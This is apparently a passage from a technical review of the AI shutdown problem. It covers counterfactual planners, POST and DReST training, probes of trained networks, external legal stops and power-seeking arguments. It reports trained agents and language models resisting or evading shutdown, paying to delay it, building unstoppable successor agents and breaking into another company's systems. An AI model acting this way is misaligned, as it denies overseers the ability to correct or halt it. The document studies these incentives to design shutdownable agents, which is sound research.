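The researchers could test whether the network used such a prediction to choose a route by editing the activations to raise or lower the predicted risk. They could also copy memory between matched runs. Conrad and colleagues copied the memory of an interrupted drone into one that had flown without interruption. The second drone's collision rate rose by 4.6%, although its position and observations stayed the same. In the corridor, the researchers would copy the memory of an interrupted robot into one that had not been interrupted. If the second robot then headed for the switch, and random changes of the same size did not have this effect, the remembered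 interruptions would be influencing its choice.

The probes might also find a prediction of the interruption, but editing it might not change the route. This would suggest that training had kept the prediction but removed its influence on the Q-values, which is consistent with the convergence argument. If the same robot took the direct route in familiar mazes but used the cable in new ones, training would have corrected only the situations it had covered.

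The experiment would need many separately trained networks, because chance events early in training can affect the result, as the Q-learning runs in the unit test show. If none of 10 networks avoided interruptions, the share of all such networks that do could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. With 30 networks, the upper limit would be about 10%. Testing one network in thousands of mazes would measure that network's behaviour more precisely but would not lower these limits.

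A version with a pretrained language model would test Yudkowsky's objection more directly, because the model could know about off switches before anyone had interrupted it. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) adapted the off-switch maze for language-model agents, describing the layout and rules without mentioning safety. But researchers would still have to train the model with an update that ignores interruptions.

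## What could extend the guarantee to a learned planner?

Until somebody runs such an experiment, designers cannot assume that a learned planner will leave the stop button alone just because its outer update ignores interruptions. Several proposals aim to make this more certain through the planner's model of the world, its preferences, the trained network, or equipment outside the agent.

### Planning in a world without the stop

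*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) proposes an agent that plans in a different world from the one it acts in. The agent's learning system records what happens in the real world and builds a prediction function, L, which gives the probable next state for each state and action. Designers put L inside a planning world whose overall structure they draw by hand, and they can leave things out of it. The agent works out the best action in the planning world and performs it in the real one.

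To build an emergency stop, Holtman gives the agent a mode, *m*, which is either "go" or "stop". Pressing the button switches the mode to "stop" for good. The agent's policy is

π(o, s, m) = π*ₚ(s) if m = go, and "do nothing" if m = stop

where *o* is the record of past observations, *s* is the current state, and π*ₚ is the best policy in the planning world. The planning world has no mode. The planner may correctly predict that somebody is about to press the button, but in the planning world it can carry on afterwards as before.

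In the corridor from earlier sections, Holtman's planner values the direct route at 44 and the detour past the switch at 42, even if it sees the overseer reaching for the button. This design is safer than keeping the button secret, because an agent might discover the secret, whereas Holtman's planner gains nothing from knowing about the button.

Holtman argues that the reward function applies only in the planning world, where the button does not reduce reward. In his view, the objection that a sufficiently intelligent agent would notice the button reducing its reward and start to resist confuses the planning world with the real agent's world. A reward function that described the real agent would have to reward it for following its policy, which includes doing nothing after a stop.

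Holtman accepts that indirect incentives remain. For example, a planner that wants to make paperclips might dismantle the button for scrap metal. He proposes keeping the equipment far from the factory and supplying cheaper metal nearby. The planner might also expect to get its way with people more easily if they cannot reach the button. It could also build a second agent that has no stop at all, which Holtman describes as an unsolved problem. The evidence for the design is mostly the construction itself, along with proofs and small simulations from his earlier work on a related agent.

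### Planners inside the learned parts

Holtman's construction works because the designers wrote the procedure that queries L and compares the results. The construction does not control what training puts inside L, which may be almost a black box. Holtman considers a model that predicts the agent's movements from a representation of the agent's hardware and ignores the action the planner is evaluating. Such a model can fit every past observation perfectly.

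In the corridor, suppose the overseer stops the robot every time his hand is on the button. Every record with his hand there then shows the robot executing "stand still" and not moving. A model could learn from these records either that "stand still" never moves the robot or that a hand on the button holds the robot in place, since both explanations fit equally well. But when the planner looks up what "forward" would do with the hand on the button, a model that learned the first explanation predicts movement, and one that learned the second predicts none. With the second model, the robot takes the detour, even though its planning world has no stop mode.

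Only trips on which the robot moved forward despite the hand could distinguish these models. The button would therefore sometimes have to fail, as it does in the convergence proof for Q-learning. Holtman relies on random exploration and a preference for simpler models, which he expects will usually select the right one.

A learned planner could also form in the part that chooses actions. Finding the exact best policy usually takes too much computation, so Holtman allows an approximate method. If designers train a neural network to do this, the planning world determines what the network experiences in training, but not what it represents internally. A pretrained network might already contain a forecast of being switched off, and nothing in Holtman's diagram would remove it.

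Designers could instead put the counterfactual into the training environment. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) describes a method by Hudson (2025) that trains agents to act as if they could reject shutdown requests without giving anything up, but to accept those requests when someone makes them. This method doesn't require a hand-built planner, but its effect in new situations depends on what the network learned from training.

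### Preferences about the time of shutdown

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes changing the planner's preferences and leaving its model alone. The planner may know exactly when a shutdown is likely and how to prevent it, but it has no preference about when the shutdown happens. Thornley calls this condition Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. A trajectory is a possible course of events, and its length is the time until the planner shuts down. A planner that satisfies POST has preferences between many trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths.

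"Preference" here describes behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses the first, and lacks a preference if it sometimes chooses each. Suppose an agent can deliver an analysis that scores 5 or 3 and shut down after 50,000 steps, or deliver one that scores 9 or 7 and shut down after 100,000 steps. Under POST, it picks at random between the analyses that score 5 and 9, and never delivers those that score 3 or 7.

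Agents can usually influence the probability of a shutdown but cannot simply choose its time. Thornley proves that POST, together with some other conditions, implies a property he calls Neutrality. If two options leave the same set of lengths possible, and one is at least as good as the other at every length and better at some length, the agent always chooses it, regardless of how probable each length is.

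Cullen and colleagues test this with prompts like the following, in which a model is summarising a legal case and can spend time on changing its chances of running longer:

| | Score if shut down at 60,000 steps | Score if shut down at 110,000 steps | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the chances alone | 3 (65% likely) | 9 (35% likely) | 5.1 |
| Change the chances | 1 (25% likely) | 7 (75% likely) | 5.5 |

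A model that maximises its expected score changes the chances, while a neutral model leaves them unchanged, because 3 is better than 1 and 9 is better than 7.

In the corridor, suppose the overseer's stop is a shutdown, all stopped trips count as equally long, and the switch lowers the risk of a stop from 50% to 1%. A stopped trip returns −20 on either route, and a completed trip returns 44 on the direct route and 42 on the detour. A neutral robot takes the direct route even if it predicts the overseer perfectly, so Neutrality applies to the kind of planner that Holtman's construction does not cover. But like safe interruptibility, Neutrality does not determine which route the robot takes if using the switch does not lower the return. It also does not apply, as stated, if the switch removes the risk of an early shutdown, because the two routes then no longer have the same possible lengths.

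### Training an agent to be neutral

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, introduced a reward function for training such agents, called DReST. The agent faces the same situation many times in a row and cannot remember its earlier choices. In round *i*, its reward is

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

where *c* is its score, *m* is the best possible score for the length it chose, *k* is the number of available lengths, and *a* is how often it has already chosen this length. The constant λ lies between 0 and 1.

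Dividing by *m* removes the advantage of long trajectories, since the best short trajectory and the best long one both count as 1. The other factor penalises repetition. With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, an agent that has chosen "long" three times in a row earns 0.85 for a perfect long trajectory in the fourth round and 1.17 for a perfect short one. The agent cannot remember its choices, so it cannot alternate between lengths, and its best option is to choose at random. Thornley and colleagues proved that any policy that maximises expected DReST reward chooses evenly between lengths and does as well as possible at each length. DReST deliberately makes a learner's later rewards depend on its earlier choices, which is the dependence that context swapping removes.

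The original experiments used a simple algorithm in a single gridworld. Cullen and colleagues trained neural networks on 976 small grids with coins to collect and a button that delays shutdown, then tested them on 200 grids with new layouts. They used PPO and A2C, neither of which the 2016 proof covers. On a scale where an even split between two episode lengths scores 1, the DReST agents scored about 0.75 and 0.77, and agents trained on an ordinary reward scored 0. The DReST agents also collected 74% of the coins available for the length they chose, compared with 67% and 64% for the ordinary-reward agents. Cullen and colleagues think the randomness kept the DReST agents from fitting the training grids too closely.

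They also tested language models, but later found that the order of the answer options had partly caused those results. *Towards shutdownable agents generalizing stochastic choice*, an update published on 7 October 2026, reports a rerun of the tests with random ordering and larger models. After DReST training, four models scored between 0.65 and 0.88 for how evenly they chose between lengths on new tasks. Perfectly random choice would have scored about 0.90 with the method used. The models picked the better work at each length almost every time.

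Prompts like the legal-case example were a harder test because in training the models had chosen a shutdown time directly, without dealing with probabilities. The table shows how often the models paid to make a later shutdown more likely. In the low-gain version, paying raised the expected score by only 0.25 to 0.6 points.

| Model | Ordinary reward | DReST | Low gain, ordinary reward | Low gain, DReST |
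|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87% | 68% | 71% | 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98% | 93% | 91% | 73% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86% | 66% | 76% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 75% | 93% | 71% |

A neutral agent would score 0% in every column. The training had an effect outside the situations it covered, but the models still paid to influence the shutdown in most cases on the main test. Random answering doesn't explain the decrease, since it would only move the rates towards 50%, and two models fell slightly below that in the low-gain test. The models also continued to refuse to pay when paying would have lowered their expected score. But the training had a larger effect when there was less to gain, which looks more like a weaker preference for running longer than no preference. The models were also giving written answers about imagined shutdowns, so the results don't show what they would do as working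 agents.

### The cost of neutrality

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* argues that neutrality makes agents less useful. It compares a neutral agent to a person who reasons that, whether or not he goes to jail, he will be richer if he doesn't pay his taxes. He overlooks that paying makes jail less likely. A neutral agent similarly overlooks that pressing a button could give it more time to do good work. In the example with the two analyses, it averages 7 points when it could get 9 every time, and the loss grows without limit as the longer job becomes more valuable. The paper suggests this loss may be unnecessary, because a request to shut down is evidence that something is wrong, and an agent that cares about people's wishes would take that evidence into account.

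The arithmetic is right, but the same insensitivity that loses the agent 2 points also keeps the corridor robot away from the switch. The loss arises only where the agent can affect its own running time, so designers can avoid much of it by setting the running time themselves. Thornley argues that neutral agents can still be useful in the ordinary sense, but Cullen and colleagues say they have not yet tested this.

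A more basic worry is that making an agent satisfy POST everywhere may be as hard as giving it the right goals. If so, POST would be a poor safeguard against wrong goals. Thornley answers that designers can reward the time of shutdown accurately because it is easy to observe, and that a simple condition should generalize to new situations more easily than human values. The language-model results give this some support, but nobody has directly compared training for POST with training for the right goals.

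POST also has the same gap as Holtman's design. A reply in the discussion of the October update concedes that a POST agent would create other agents if that helped at every possible trajectory length. It adds that exact copies would be neutral too, and that the original would not sacrifice anything to hide its actions from people who might shut it down.

### Checking the trained network

Designers who can't be sure what training produced could inspect the trained network with the probes and edits from the previous section's experiment. They would change the network's forecast of an interruption and check whether its plan changes. The Sokoban edits show that part of this is feasible.

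If the plan changes, the network uses the forecast, but a lack of change is harder to interpret. In Ma and Rui's rhyme experiment, Llama-3.1-70B was using information about the rhyme at the last word of the line, so someone who tested it only at the line break might have concluded that it did not use that information.

A forecast of an interruption could be spread out in the same way. A network might represent it as a person near the button, as a camera image that stops changing, or as a trip that ends early, and each of these might affect the plan separately. If the network uses one of these representations, and edits to it work 88% of the time, as the best Sokoban edits did, five independent edits would all fail about 2 or 3 times in 100,000. Five failures would therefore be good evidence that the network ignores that representation in the situations tested, but not that it ignores the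 others.

Current methods could thus certify that a particular representation drives a small network's choices in particular mazes, but not that forecasts of interruptions never drive its choices. Researchers' account of even the Sokoban network they understand best is incomplete, because channels outside the known plan help to solve levels. Deleting every forecast that researchers find would not guarantee that forecasts have no influence either, for the same reasons that filtering the pretraining text would not.

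Plan-reading is more promising as an alarm, which doesn't have to be complete to be useful. Holtman suggests that software could add up the predicted probability that an agent will enter a protected area over the next few hundred steps, and alert people or stop the agent before it gets there. The software can take these probabilities directly from the planning world if designers built the planner, but a learned planner would need a probe to supply them, and the alarm would miss whatever the probe missed.

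### Stops outside the agent

An external stop does not depend on what the agent predicts or prefers. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. *The Law of Stop* uses this case to argue that lawmakers should treat stopping as an institution, with rules about who may stop a system, what evidence they need, and what happens if the stop fails.

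The paper examined 1,213 incidents of harm involving AI and found that nobody stopped the system in about 80% of them. Where a stop had been possible, what was missing was usually the technical means for agentic systems and the legal authority for harms such as misinformation. These percentages are rough because two language models classified the incidents, and recorded incidents are not a random sample. Only seven of 40 laws and other governance instruments contained binding requirements for stopping a system.

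*The Law of Stop* proposes a duty to maintain a working stop at every site where people can halt an agentic system, emergency powers to order a stop at the infrastructure level, and fallbacks that don't rely on AI. It also describes an accident that shows the limits of equipment. In February 2026, a man became trapped in an escalator at a station near Boston and later died. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes before an employee pressed the clearly marked stop button.

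The main weakness of an external stop is that it doesn't change the agent's incentives. A planner that expects to be stopped, and to do worse as a result, still has a reason to prevent it. So does a tabular Q-learner if the stop cuts the power. The usual response is to use several stops. Two independent stops that each fail once in 20 attempts would both fail once in 400. But if a planner works against both, their failures are no longer independent and this calculation doesn't hold. External stops are therefore most reliable when the agent's actions cannot affect them, which designers can check without understanding the network's goals.

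Operators who try to stop an agent also cannot rely on it to say that it will not comply. In tests by Biyani and colleagues, only 17% of non-compliant responses on SWE-bench and 29% on Terminal-Bench were explicit refusals or postponements.

### What each approach would have to prove

| Acts on | What would need proof | What exists so far |
|---|---|---|
| The outer update | Training leads to the behaviour that is best without interruptions | Proofs for Q-learning and Safe Sarsa with tables, in the limit |
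| The planner's model | No part of the planner counts a stop as a loss of control | True by design for Holtman's planner if L is accurate, but not for a planner inside L |
| The objective | The agent is neutral about shutdown times in situations outside training | A theorem about policies that maximise the DReST reward, and a partial effect in four language models |
| The trained network | The agent never gives up reward to avoid an interruption, in any situation | Tests of particular representations and situations |
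| Equipment outside the agent | The stop works whatever the agent does | Evidence about individual mechanisms |

A proof of how the planner behaves in every situation would make proofs about the update, the model and the objective unnecessary. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) takes this view of deployed systems, for which only the resulting policy matters, not how training handled interventions. But good behaviour in training, however extensive, doesn't prove how the planner will behave in every situation.

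*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) gives a formal reason why a trained agent may avoid shutdown. The argument concerns an agent in a new situation from which it cannot return to any state it encountered in training. It can either shut down or go to a state that it can keep revisiting. If its learned objective gives shutdown a value of 3 and the other state a value of 1 per visit, and repeated visits are worth twice as much as one visit after discounting, the agent shuts down because 3 is more than 2. If the two values are swapped, shutdown is worth 1 and the other state is worth 3 × 2 = 6, so the agent stays on. Both objectives fit the training data because they produce the same behaviour in training. When there are many such states to revisit, most of the objectives that fit the data favour avoiding shutdown.

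To conclude that agents will probably avoid shutdown, one must also assume that training is equally likely to produce any of these objectives. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* rejects this assumption because networks generalise from similar cases. For example, a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one just because it has never encountered an albino snake.

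Biyani and colleagues' results support this objection. If all objectives that fit the training data were equally likely, models should often have resisted stopping, but they rarely did when they could verify the request to stop. The models' developers may have trained them on similar requests. Still, no model complied in every scenario. Generalisation made compliance likely in these tests, but a guarantee would also have to rule out the cases where models did not comply.
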